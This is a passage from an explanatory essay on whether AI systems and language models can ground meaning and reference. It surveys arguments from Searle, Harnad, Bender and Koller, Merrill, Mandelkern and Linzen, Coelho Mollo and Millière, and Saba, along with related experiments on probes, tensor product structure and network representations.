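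The theory extends naturally to trained networks. Training keeps the connection strengths that help a network answer correctly, so we can say that the detector's function is to detect horses and that it malfunctions when it accepts the cow. Cappelen and Dever suggest a theory of this type to explain how an AI system applies a predicate to someone, as SmartCredit does when it classifies Lucie as a high risk.

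However, a history of success may fit more than one function. A frog snaps at any small dark thing that moves past it, including a pellet thrown by an experimenter. Snapping benefited its ancestors because most such things in their ponds were flies, so the function of the frog's signal might be to detect flies, food, or small dark moving things. Similarly, if every picture of a horse in a training set also shows grass, training rewards a network equally for detecting horses or grass. The designers can insist that they meant horses, but then the meaning comes partly from them, which Taddeo and Floridi prohibit.

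### Can relations among symbols be enough?

Unlike Searle, the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport thinks that relations among a system's internal symbols can be enough for it to understand language. *What Did You Mean by That?* (Rapaport, 2003) defends this view, which he calls "syntactic semantics".

Semantics normally relates two separate domains, the symbols and the things they stand for. Rapaport proposes bringing both inside the system. When a person sees a bee, the bee causes some neurons to fire, and the person's concept of a bee consists of other neurons firing. The connection between the two is a relation within a single domain, which makes it a matter of syntax. Similarly, a computer with a camera could manipulate symbols to connect the data that the bee caused with the data that stand for the word "bee".

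A second argument starts from the same regress as Harnad's dictionary. To understand one thing in terms of another, we must already understand the other, and this can't go on forever. Harnad ends the regress with sensory detectors, while Rapaport ends it with symbols that the system understands just by being skilled at manipulating them. In the same way, a student can solve equations by following the rules, without picturing each equation as a balanced pair of scales.

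On this theory, a word's meaning for someone is its place in that person's whole network of symbols. Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that no two people have the same network, so no two people would ever mean the same thing. Rapaport accepts this, but thinks people come close enough for most purposes and correct the remaining misunderstandings by talking.

Talking may not reveal every misunderstanding, though. The two robots described earlier have a single axiom about blocks, and one robot uses "on" to mean under. They could exchange sentences about imaginary blocks indefinitely without discovering the difference. They would discover it once they looked at the same real blocks, but then the meaning of their words would depend partly on those blocks.

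Rapaport allows that external things cause some of our internal symbols, but regards this as unnecessary for explaining how a mind works. He may be right about how a system makes sense of its own symbols. But the relations among symbols can't determine what they refer to, because Putnam's permutations change the referents while preserving all of those relations. People usually want to know both how a symbol is understood and what it refers to. In Rapaport's example, someone warns a friend about a large bee, and the friend needs to know whether there is one.

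### Does meaning need a conscious subject?

Even a robot that applied every word correctly might lack something. According to *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized in artificial agents* (2015), Harnad's problem concerns how symbols refer to physical things, and solving it would not explain aboutness, or intentionality, in general. Searle was asking about intentionality. The usual form of the argument distinguishes two kinds of it:

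1. The words in a book are about something only because people interpret them. Their intentionality is derived.
2. Interpretation has to start somewhere, so something must have original intentionality, which doesn't depend on another interpreter. Human thoughts have it.
3. A computer's symbols are like the words in a book, since they are about something only for the people who program and use the computer.
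4. Therefore, a computer does not understand its symbols, however well it uses them.

Searle attributed original intentionality to the causal powers of the brain, and later connected meaning with consciousness. That connection is the main thesis of Masi's *Can There Be Meaning Without Conscious Experience?* (2026). Masi accepts that cameras, bodies and human feedback may improve a system's "functional grounding", its ability to use symbols competently. But none of them explains why a symbol should mean anything *to* the system. Masi argues that such meaning plausibly requires conscious experience, such as the felt redness of blood or the pain of a toothache.

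Functionalists reject the Chinese room argument. They hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, just as anything that holds a door open is a doorstop. The functionalist Georges Rey describes a system that perceives, draws inferences, makes decisions based on its goals and translates Chinese into its own internal representations. To explain its behaviour, we would have to credit it with the same beliefs and understanding as a Chinese speaker. On this view, the system lacks nothing that understanding requires, and the Chinese room is misleading because a person following a rulebook for conversation has little of that structure.

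The third premise also looks weaker for robots than for books. If a robot uses an internal symbol for its charger to find the charger when its battery runs low, the symbol goes on guiding it even when no user is present. Defenders of the argument can reply that the robot's designers gave it the goal of recharging. Daniel Dennett countered that natural selection shaped human brains and their goals, so if having a designer makes intentionality derived, ours is derived too. Searle's supporters will answer that natural selection, unlike a designer, interprets nothing, and that we know from experience that our thoughts mean something to us.

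The disagreement is about whether a symbol's meaning something to a subject is a fact beyond everything a system can do and how it does it. Müller calls this the hard problem of symbol grounding, after David Chalmers's hard problem of consciousness, and suspects that it may be badly formed. Müller recommends working on the easy problem, which is to explain and reproduce the role meaning plays in behaviour.

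If Searle is right, no computer understands anything just by running a program, even one that perfectly simulates a brain, but a machine built to have a brain's causal powers might. If Masi is right, a robot could pass every test of competence without understanding a word. If the functionalists are right, a computer could understand, and we could gather evidence of its understanding by studying how its internal states work together. Externalists such as Putnam would also ask where the computer had learned its words.

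None of this implies that an unconscious system must be unreliable. Masi suggests that general intelligence may require conscious understanding, and points to language models' difficulties with common sense and abstract reasoning. Since the paper first appeared in December 2024, newer models have overcome many of these difficulties, though no one has shown that they are conscious. Harnad wrote in 1990 that if programs could do everything we wanted with ungrounded symbols, there would be no reason to demand that the symbols have meaning of their own. He thought grounding might still improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision.

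## Can a system learn meaning from text alone?

Language models closely resemble Harnad's imagined learner, who has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. A model's training starts with a very large collection of text, cut into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model turns every token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and uses the vectors to predict the next token. Training adjusts the model to make the token that actually came next more probable. This process involves no contact with actual horses, yet the model usually gives sensible answers to questions about them.

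### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argued that no system can learn meaning from form alone. Form is whatever people can observe of language, such as marks, sounds or bytes. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. It can be written as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent, a purpose for which someone can use *e*. Understanding *e* means working out *i* from it. When someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns a physical window in the room, which is not part of the string.

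A second relation pairs each expression with its conventional meaning, which stays the same in every use. Bender and Koller leave open what conventional meanings are, but require some way of testing them for truth against a model of the world, so an intension would qualify. A listener combines the conventional meaning with knowledge of the situation. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", for example, the listener has to work out that this means posing with a hand inside the coat. A learner that receives only text sees only the expressions in both relations, and Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn what they are paired with.

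They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages by telegraph. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English, but it learns to predict B's replies from statistical patterns. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It manages small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out, the octopus can only send something B used to say, such as "Cool idea, great job!" Later, a bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus cannot help because it has no idea what sticks or bears are.

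Bender and Koller tried the plea about the bear on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!" GPT-2 also failed to complete "Three plus five equals", and they thought any pure language model would fail too. *To Dissect an Octopus* (Michael, 2020) reports that, within months, the blogger Gwern Branwen found that GPT-3 got such sums right and, with some coaxing, produced reasonable advice about the bear.

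Michael thinks that neither result settles much, because the octopus story is an illustration, not a test. Bender and Koller claim only that some sufficiently sensitive test would expose the octopus. However many tests a system passes, this claim could still be true, so it is of little use to an engineer who needs to know where a system will fail. They add that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This assumes that a learner without meaning can only memorise, but GPT-3 could do sums it had not seen.

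Bender and Koller also give the example of a language model that learns from all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, without seeing any program run. They think it would be absurd to expect this model to execute a program. They concede that the code includes unit tests, in which programmers write down what output a piece of code should give for a certain input, but argue that a learner able to recognise and interpret these tests would already have partial grounding.

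Their argument also applies, at most, to the first stage of training today's chatbots. They use "language model" to mean a system trained only to predict strings, and they allow that a system might learn some meaning from photographs paired with text, or from examples that people have labelled. Developers now train chatbots further on human judgements of their answers, and many chatbots also take images as input.

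### A learner that asks about equivalence

The concession about unit tests led to a mathematical version of the question. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) imagine a learner that can query whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, meaning the text to their left and right. A unit test supplies one such answer, because programmers usually write tests they expect to pass. The English sentence "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" provides similar information.

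The learner never sees the values themselves. Its task has two stages:

1. It may ask any finite number of questions about an expression, and must then produce a representation of it.
2. A second program receives the representations of two expressions and a context. Without asking anything more, it must decide whether the expressions have the same value there.

If the second program is always right, for every language in some class, the learner can emulate the meanings of that class.

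This is possible for strongly transparent languages, in which an expression has the same value in every context where it can occur. Sums of whole numbers are an example, because 2+6 is 8 wherever it appears. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and queries whether each one equals the expression. It stops at the first "yes" and returns that string's position. For both "2+6" and "5+3" it stops at "8", so they get the same representation, while for "4+5" it stops at "9". The search always ends, because the expression itself is in the list. The second program only has to compare two positions, and strong transparency guarantees that its answer holds in every context.

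This learner does not know that "8" stands for a number. Putnam's permutations apply to it directly, because reshuffling what the expressions stand for would not change the answer to any question. Merrill and colleagues accept that if understanding means identifying what words refer to in the world, an ungrounded system cannot do it in any direct sense. They ask whether it could track which expressions have the same value.

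Most programming languages are not strongly transparent, because the same name can have different values in different programs. Merrill and colleagues show that this can make emulation impossible. Their example uses short Python programs like this one:

```
def leq():
    return 5 < M
print(leq())
```

The first two lines define `leq()`, which is true if 5 is less than *M*. Other programs have another number in place of 5, so `leq` names a different function in each. *M* is the same in every program of a given language, but the learner doesn't know its value, which could be any natural number or infinity. The question is whether `leq()` has the same value as `True`.

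Suppose *M* is infinite. Every answer the learner gets is "yes", and at some point it has to stop asking. Say 1,000 is the largest number it has asked about. If *M* were 1,001, the learner would have received the same answers and produced the same representations. But in the program with 1,001 in place of 5, `leq()` is true if *M* is infinite and false if *M* is 1,001. Whatever the second program outputs, it will be wrong for one of the two languages. If the learner stops later, the same problem arises with a larger number.

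The proof is sound, but it depends on allowing programs with numbers of any size and tolerating no mistakes. Merrill and colleagues point out that if the numbers have an upper limit, the learner can find what it needs by repeatedly halving the range. With a limit of a million, this takes about twenty questions.

The proof also probably doesn't reveal a weakness specific to text. Even if the learner could run the programs and saw "True" printed for every number up to 1,000, it still would not know whether *M* was 1,001 or infinite. Carnap had noticed the same limit in a robot with a camera, since no finite series of trials can establish how it would respond to every possible object.

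### Two languages that differ in one rule

In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022), Wu, Merrill and colleagues tested whether real networks benefit from strong transparency. They invented a language of logical formulas using T (true), F (false), "and", "or" and "not", and generated 819.2 million training strings of the form *a* = *b*, where *a* and *b* are formulas with the same truth value. T and F never appeared alone on either side of the equals sign, so no string directly gave a formula's truth value.

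Then they altered one rule and trained new networks. In the altered language, "(not T)" also changes every T to F in the part of the formula joined to it, and "(not F)" changes every F there to T. For example, "((not T) or (T and T))" is true in ordinary logic. In the altered language, the second half becomes "(F and F)", so the whole formula is false. The value of T now depends on its surroundings, so the language is no longer strongly transparent.

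The researchers trained two types of network, each with about 87 million adjustable numbers. One predicted the next token, like GPT-2, and the other filled in blanks, like Google's BERT. To find out what the networks had learned, the researchers froze them and trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's vectors for two new formulas and predicts whether the formulas have the same value. They used a simple probe and one that could give more weight to some positions in a formula. They also tested the networks without a probe, by checking whether a network gave a higher probability to the correct choice of T or F for a blank, a test on which guessing would score 50 per cent.

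| Network and test | Transparent language (%) | Altered language (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token, simple probe | 98.8 | 79.9 |
| Next-token, weighted probe | 100.0 | 82.5 |
| Next-token, no probe | 97.0 | 91.1 |
| Fill-in, simple probe | 50.1 | 49.5 |
| Fill-in, weighted probe | 63.8 | 49.7 |
| Fill-in, no probe | 95.4 | 50.4 |

Probes on untrained networks scored about 50 per cent, so the probes had not learned logic by themselves. The next-token network had learned to evaluate formulas from form alone, which Bender and Koller had thought beyond a pure language model. Its scores fell in the altered language but stayed well above chance, although one of the five runs behind the figure of 82.5 failed, scoring about 50. The fill-in network fell to chance on every test. A short program could apply the altered rule perfectly, so these results show only that context-dependence made learning harder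 for these networks.

The success in the transparent language also depended on added strings. Alongside each string *a* = *b*, the researchers included *b* = *a*, *a* = *a* and *b* = *b*. The simple probe on the next-token network scored 50.5 per cent without these additions, 50.3 with only the reversed strings, 92.7 with only the strings that equate a formula with itself, and 98.8 with both. Ordinary text doesn't include such strings systematically, since people rarely write sentences like "Corgis are corgis".

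### Superman and Yuri Gagarin

English has opaque contexts, and Wu and colleagues prove that a language with such contexts cannot be strongly transparent if the meaning of a sentence depends only on the meanings of its parts. Their example is Lois Lane, who believes that Superman is a hero but does not know that he is Clark Kent.

1. "Superman" and "Clark Kent" denote the same person.
2. If English were strongly transparent, both names would still denote that person after "Lois Lane believes".
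3. "Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero" and "Lois Lane believes Clark Kent is a hero" would then have the same parts with the same meanings, so they would be true in the same circumstances.
4. They are not, so English is not strongly transparent.

The first step assumes that a name on its own denotes its extension. Frege would agree, since he held that names denote something else after "believes". McCarthy's notation avoids the conclusion by using separate terms for the person and the concept, but language models learn from text that isn't written in that notation. The proof also doesn't show that emulating English is impossible, because some languages that are not strongly transparent can be emulated.

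The researchers then probed the largest versions of GPT-2 and BERT for this feature of English. "He speaks Lao" is equivalent to "He speaks the official language of Laos", but "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" is not equivalent to "She wants to meet the first person in space", because she may be a neighbour of Gagarin's who has never heard about his flight. The probes scored 100 per cent on simple pairs like these, but they could do so just by detecting verbs such as "wants".

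To rule this out, the researchers put both kinds of clause in every sentence and changed the description in only one clause. The scores fell to 50.4 per cent for GPT-2 and 51.0 for BERT. The GPT-2 probe usually labelled pairs "equivalent", so it classified 85.3 per cent of the equivalent pairs correctly but only 15.5 per cent of the others. The researchers also compared the networks' vectors without a probe and found no significant difference between the two kinds of sentence.

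BERT and GPT-2 are old networks, released in 2018 and 2019. GPT-2, the larger, has 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, while leading models had more than 100 billion by 2023. Even for these two networks, the failure of one kind of probe does not prove that the information was missing, and further experiments by Wu and colleagues suggest that such networks can learn the distinction from labelled examples. Newer tests would be needed to show whether current models handle belief reports correctly.

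### Words that come with a history

Bender and Koller treat text as bare form. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) reply that the words in a training set have histories that connect them to things, whether or not the learner knows those histories. They apply the causal theory of reference, which Kripke illustrated with Gödel and Schmidt, to language models.

They compare two ways of producing the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In one, ants crawling through sand happen to leave marks in that shape. In the other, a student called Luke texts it to someone after reading a short, mistaken article. The ants' marks mean nothing. Luke's message is false, because Gödel proved this, but it is still about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is wrong, but he can refer to Peano because he has joined a community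 whose use of the name goes back to him.

Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have settled whether a language model that learns the name from the same article has joined that community too. The most serious doubt is about intention. Luke intends to use "Peano" as other people do, and a language model may have no such intention. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this intention can't require much reflection, because small children refer to things without any idea of what a linguistic community is. Whether a language model can have even a minimal intention of this kind remains open.

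They end with the example of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen of text, which he learns to use and answer. Most people would say that Izzy refers to Peano when he writes the name, although he is as isolated from the world as a language model. But the example may be persuasive because one of Izzy's messages is "Get me out of here!", and we readily believe that a human being in a tank wants to get out. Someone who doubts that language models want or intend anything will not think the two cases are alike.

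Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, this kind of reference requires little knowledge. Luke successfully refers to Peano despite knowing almost nothing accurate about him. A system could therefore refer to everything it mentions and still be unreliable, so a connection through history alone gives no reason to expect robustness.

### Five kinds of grounding

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask a related question about what happens inside the network. Their paper *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which first circulated in 2023 and appeared in its final form in February 2026, restates Harnad's problem for vectors. How could a list of numbers be about dogs, independently of anyone who interprets it? They think the debate has confused five things that researchers call grounding:

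| Kind | What it connects | Example for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | a representation and a thing in the world | the word and a dog |
| Sensorimotor | a concept and perceptions or movements represented in the same mind | the concept and a mental image of a dog |
| Relational | a word and other words | "dog", "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | two speakers' uses of a word | checking that both mean the same animal |
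| Epistemic | a word and stored information | a database of facts about dogs |

*The Vector Grounding Problem* argues that only the first kind of grounding solves Harnad's problem. The other four connect representations to further representations, and leave open how those further representations come to be about anything. Harnad's own proposal is sensorimotor, because it ties the symbol "horse" to stored copies of what a camera or an eye received. Those copies have causal links to horses, but then those links ground the symbol, rather than its tie to the copies.

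Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network's words would be tied to many sights, sounds and movements, but it would be learning to continue human recordings, just as a language model learns to continue human text. It would have far more information about the world than a language model has, but the same kind of access to it.

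Referential grounding, on their account, has two conditions, which they take from teleosemantics, the theory that explains a signal's meaning by its function:

- An internal state must carry information about something in the world, though the causal chain may be long.
- Evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carries that information.

Text can meet the first condition because the people who wrote it were responding to the world. Most of us also learn about quarks and ancient cities through other people's words. The second condition is harder to meet, because training on text rewards a network for predicting words, whether or not the text is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on fine-tuning, further training in which developers reward a chatbot for helpful and accurate answers. If an internal state survives this training because it helps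 the network give true answers about dogs, its function is to carry information about dogs.

More tentatively, *Grounded Meaning and Robust AI* suggests that prediction alone may be enough in some narrow domains. Researchers have trained networks only on lists of board game moves and found internal states that track the positions of the pieces and influence which move the network predicts. Tracking the pieces helps the network predict moves because the legal moves depend on where the pieces are.

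The argument from fine-tuning has a weakness similar to that of the SmartCredit case, where the system's output might represent either creditworthiness or the assessors' opinions. When people judge a chatbot's answers, training rewards the answers they believe are accurate, which are not always accurate. The states that training selects might therefore have the function of tracking the judges' beliefs. The argument is stronger where developers can check answers independently, for instance by running code.

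Others object to the whole approach. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on a 2026 restatement of the argument by Coelho Mollo and Millière, notes that engineers also tune industrial controllers so that their internal states guide successful behaviour, and asks what the difference is. A defender could accept that a controller's states represent something simple, such as a temperature, because Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that a system with grounded states understands anything. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

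### Borrowed meaning

Luciano Floridi and Taddeo had earlier ruled out any meaning supplied by designers or users. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue that these models get around the symbol grounding problem without solving it, because they use text that people have already grounded.

They compare two ways a person with a question can arrive at claims about the world. The person can interpret reliable texts, or write a prompt and interpret the model's answer. Each way yields a set of propositions, where a proposition is a set of possible worlds. The model's answer is sound if an ideally competent reader could have drawn every proposition in it from the texts, and any other proposition counts as a hallucination. People can also learn from direct experience, which the model lacks.

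On this definition, a hallucination can happen to be true, and an answer can be false without being a hallucination. For example, a model trained only on astronomy books from about 1750, before Uranus was discovered, would be wrong but not hallucinating if it answered that there were six planets. The analysis also explains why vague prompts are risky. Two people may type "Where is Paris?", one meaning Paris, France, and the other Paris, Texas. An answer is safe for both only if it is limited to what each could have found in the texts.

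Floridi and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are intrinsic to the design of language models, but their definitions do not show how common hallucinations must be. They recommend better data, tools and checking so that models answer more questions soundly. Whether "circumvent" is the right word depends on how much a system can borrow and still have meaning. People borrow most of their words too, though they connect at least some of them to things they have seen and touched.

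Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that any reference in a language model would be borrowed from human practice and asks what form it would take inside the network. Rhee, a physicist, thinks philosophers have pictured reference too simply, as a line from one word to one thing. Nobody can inspect such a line in another person's mind. We judge that someone is referring to Paris because they can answer questions about it, distinguish it from other places, accept corrections and stay on the subject. Rhee calls the structure behind these abilities a referential profile. In people, it includes memories, perceptions and feelings as well as descriptions and inferences.

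A language model has no memories of Paris, but its training turns relations among words into relations among numbers. Each city's profile is spread over many of these numbers, which also encode other profiles, so the model uses the surrounding text to distinguish Paris, France, from Paris, Texas. As evidence, Rhee cites research that has found internal features corresponding to particular people, places and facts. Rhee calls this evidence indirect and does not take it to show that models refer as people do.

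A causal chain may explain why Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano, but his poor profile explains why he gets the facts wrong. A profile alone cannot fix the referent, because it consists of relations, which Putnam's permutations preserve. Still, the quality of the profile probably matters more than the chain to someone who wants a reliable system.

### What text supplies and what it leaves out

For some subjects, the pattern of words is enough to recover much of the structure of the world. *The Vector Grounding Problem* describes a study by Liétard and colleagues (2021), who found that language models' vectors for cities carried some information about the cities' geographical coordinates, with larger models doing better. Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave models a few examples that matched words such as "left" and "right" to positions in a simple grid made of text characters. GPT-3 could then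 apply related words that the examples had not covered, even when the researchers rotated the whole grid. Given a few colour names matched to numerical colour codes, it could also match new colours, while smaller models did worse.

The rotated grids are a small, practical version of the permutation problem. GPT-3 had learned from text how directions relate to one another. Those relations don't determine which way is left on a particular grid, but a few examples were enough to show it. Grounding may therefore need much less data than learning a language does, at least where the relations among words closely match the relations among things.

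Text seems to supply less about what things are like to perceive and handle. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (2025), Xu and colleagues compared human and model ratings of about 4,400 words. The ratings covered features such as emotional tone, how strongly people experience a thing through each sense, and how much they use body parts such as the hands or feet when dealing with it. The models' ratings were closest to people's on features that involve neither the senses nor movement, less close on sensory features, and least close on movement features. Models also trained on images gave ratings closer to people's on visual features.

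One would expect this if text alone gives an incomplete profile and pictures fill in part of it. But ratings measure what a model writes about a concept, not whether it could recognise or handle the thing. Models trained with and without images may also differ in other ways, so we cannot be confident that the images caused the improvement.

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. A model that takes in images may learn only patterns of pixels, and a language model that passes commands to a robot's separate control system gains nothing from the robot's movements. In the 2026 restatement, they attach more importance to systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which is trained on a combination of images, language, the robot's joint positions and records of its actions. In these systems, training keeps some internal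 states because they help the robot choose successful actions.

They add that even a grounded state may not match any human concept. A network might track whatever feature of the world helps it predict text, earn rewards or move an arm, and that feature might group things differently from any word we have. A robot that has learned to lift cups could be tracking a graspable edge of a certain width, in which case it would treat the rim of a bucket the same way as the rim of a cup.

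## Do neural networks represent only extensions?

A robot that tracks graspable edges instead of cups at least follows some condition, even if its designers meant another. The computer scientist Walid Saba thinks that neural networks cannot represent such conditions at all, whatever their training. Saba made the argument in an essay for The Gradient, *Machine Learning Won't Solve Natural Language Understanding* (2021):

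1. Natural language is full of opaque contexts, in which terms of equal value are not always interchangeable.
2. Neural networks operate on numerical representations of objects, not on their symbolic and structural properties, so they capture only values.
3. Therefore, neural networks cannot represent intensions or handle those contexts.

One example, which Saba also gives in *NL Is Not NLP++*, is "I saw Mary teaching her little brother that 7 + 9 = 16". The square root of 256 is 16, but it would be false to report that Mary was teaching him that 7 + 9 = √256. In another example, Aristotle was the tutor of Alexander the Great. "Perhaps Aristotle was not the tutor of Alexander the Great" is sensible, but replacing "the tutor of Alexander the Great" with "Aristotle" produces "Perhaps Aristotle was not Aristotle".

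Saba adds that this limitation is "the real reason they will always be susceptible to adversarial attacks", in which someone slightly changes an input to cause a wrong answer. The essay gives no argument for this claim.

### Values, conditions and numbers

The first premise is true, as Frege's examples showed. The second is harder to defend, because a trained classifier gives an answer for any image of the right size, including a drawing of a unicorn, and not just for the labelled examples it was trained on. If we show a classifier the dog, the frog and the jellyfish from the first table as they are in each of the three worlds, the possible patterns of yes and no answers correspond exactly to the 512 possible intensions. A classifier therefore computes something close to an intension in Carnap's sense, much as Carnap's robot did.

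The match is not perfect, because a classifier receives only the appearance of a thing. If pictures of water and Putnam's XYZ were the same, it would have to classify them the same way.

Saba could also reply that a system can follow a condition without representing it. A thermostat responds correctly to temperatures it has never been exposed to, but it can't represent what John thinks about the temperature. Understanding a sentence about John's thoughts seems to require representing them. This objection is better than the original, and answering it requires evidence about language models.

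In the arithmetic example, "16" and "√256" pick out the same number in every possible world, so they differ only hyperintensionally. Saba counts this as a difference in intension because he defines an intension as the set of all an object's attributes, and value is only one of them. *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed* (2024) illustrates the definition with 2 × (3 + 4) and 6 + 8, which both equal 14, though the first contains more operators and numbers. Possible-world semantics doesn't distinguish such expressions either, yet it represents more than extensions, so failing to distinguish them doesn't show that a neural network represents only extensions. The example about Aristotle is a fairer test, since someone else could have taught Alexander.

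The attributes in Saba's definition also belong to the expressions, not to the number 14, and a language model receives expressions. It receives "16" and "√256" as different tokens and has to learn that they are equal.

Running on numbers also doesn't determine what a system represents. A computer that uses McCarthy's notation can distinguish the number *telephone(mike)* from the concept *Telephone(Mike)*, even though it stores both as ones and zeros. If operating on numbers ruled out intensions, no digital computer could represent them, even one running the symbolic system Saba proposes instead.

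Saba (2023), in *Stochastic LLMs do not Understand Language*, gives a stronger version of the argument. A network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results, and infinitely many combinations of inputs and weights could produce the same output, such as 0.87. A symbolic program can keep a tree that records how it reached a result, but Saba argues that a network loses the parts once it has combined them. If so, a network could not keep the structure of "7 + 9" while computing its value.

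### Symbols inside vectors

Adding vectors can destroy structure. If a network represented a sentence by adding the vectors for its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. But in 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky described a way to add vectors without losing the order. His method pairs each element of a structure (the filler) with a vector for its position (the role).

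Leaving out the verb, let "cats" be (2, 1), "dogs" be (1, 3), the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role be (0, 1). To combine a filler with a role, we multiply every number in one by every number in the other, which gives a grid of four numbers. We then add the grids:

| | "cats" as subject | "dogs" as object | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Second row | 1, 0 | 0, 3 | 1, 3 |

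In the sum, the first column is (2, 1), the vector for "cats", and the second is (1, 3), the vector for "dogs". For "dogs chase cats", the columns would be swapped. The general formula is *W*(Σ *fᵢ* ⊗ *rᵢ*) + *b*, where *fᵢ* and *rᵢ* are the fillers and roles and ⊗ is the multiplication just described. *W* and *b* stretch, rotate and shift the sum, so the final numbers may look disordered even though the structure is still there.

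Nobody designs ordinary networks to use this formula. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether they come to use something like it anyway:

1. The researchers chose a hypothesis about the roles, such as each letter's position counted from both ends of a list.
2. They fitted the formula to the vectors that a trained network produced.
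3. They replaced the network's vectors with the formula's.
4. They checked whether the rest of the network still gave the right output.

They began with small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. Four network designs and three tasks gave twelve combinations. With positions counted from both ends, the average accuracy after the replacement was 97.3 per cent in one combination and above 99 per cent in the other eleven. A version of the formula that ignored order did badly on these tasks but worked well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter.

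The researchers then tested GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI language model whose weights are public, on arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of computer code and three kinds of sentence rewriting. In every layer, they replaced the vectors for the part of the prompt that changed. With roles suited to each task, average accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of the original model's.

They could also edit a single part of a representation by subtracting the formula's vector for one filler-role pair and adding the vector for another. For example, changing the 3 to an 8 in the representation of −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8 per cent of the time. Another edit moved an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject. The average success rate across 31 types of edit was 90.3 per cent.

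These results are strong evidence against the claim that networks lose the parts when they combine them. A representation that preserves numbers and their positions can distinguish "7 + 9" from "16", much as Lewis's trees do. But knowing that "polite" describes the subject of a sentence is not enough to determine which people are polite. The experiments show how networks encode an expression's structure, not whether they have the right intensions for its words. The researchers also had to supply the roles, the prompts followed narrow templates, and none of the six tasks was about belief.

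Orderly structure also doesn't guarantee that a network will handle new combinations. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen in which networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made errors when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop the structure only for combinations that appear in their training data.

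### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, are less confident that training produces orderly representations. They compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of one pixel and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input.

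The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked from a set of 15. The second had the same arrangement of units, but the researchers gave it random weights and trained it in the conventional way to reproduce the skull. The two networks produce effectively identical pictures.

The networks differ greatly internally. In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appears in early layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the symmetry appears only in the output, and many units show patterns that don't resemble any part of a skull.

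The difference shows in the picture when someone changes a weight. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network makes the mouth taller or shorter, and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, similar changes distort the picture and usually break its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues chose which changes to illustrate, but they published the full set and describe their selection as broadly representative.

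The two networks agree on every possible input, so they compute the same function and differ only in how they compute it. Tichý would say that they follow different procedures. Because of this difference, an engineer who plans to adapt the network to draw other faces should prefer the Picbreeder network, though one who only wants this skull could use either.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have similar hidden disorder. Their evidence includes a test in which GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but answered 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. This suggests that GPT-3 had no single procedure for adding. Such errors become rarer in larger models, but Kumar and colleagues point out that the disorder could remain even when the errors disappear. Correct answers therefore can't count against their hypothesis, and testing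 it requires looking inside the networks.

McCoy and colleagues did look inside conventionally trained networks and found considerable order. Their result is compatible with the other one because it concerns how a network encodes its current input, not how its weights store what it has learned. GPT-3 could have encoded "3 chickens" neatly and still used separate procedures for adding chickens and adding pencils.

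### What someone believes and what is true

Saba tested language models on opaque contexts. In the 2023 paper, a chatbot agreed that √256 could replace 16 in the sentence about Mary. It also turned "John thinks Madrid was not always the capital of Spain" into "John thinks Madrid was not always Madrid". *Reinterpreting ‘the Company a Word Keeps’* (Saba, 2024) reports similar failures by several language models, of which GPT-4 and Llama 3 did best. Told that Olga is a client and that Devon knows all clients are students, they inferred that Devon knows Olga is a student, though Devon may not know that she is a client. McCarthy wanted to prevent a similar mistake in programs that reason about what Pat knows.

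These are real errors, but Saba reports individual answers without failure rates. The errors show that language models available in 2023 and 2024 could fail, but they don't establish Saba's prediction that networks "will always fail".

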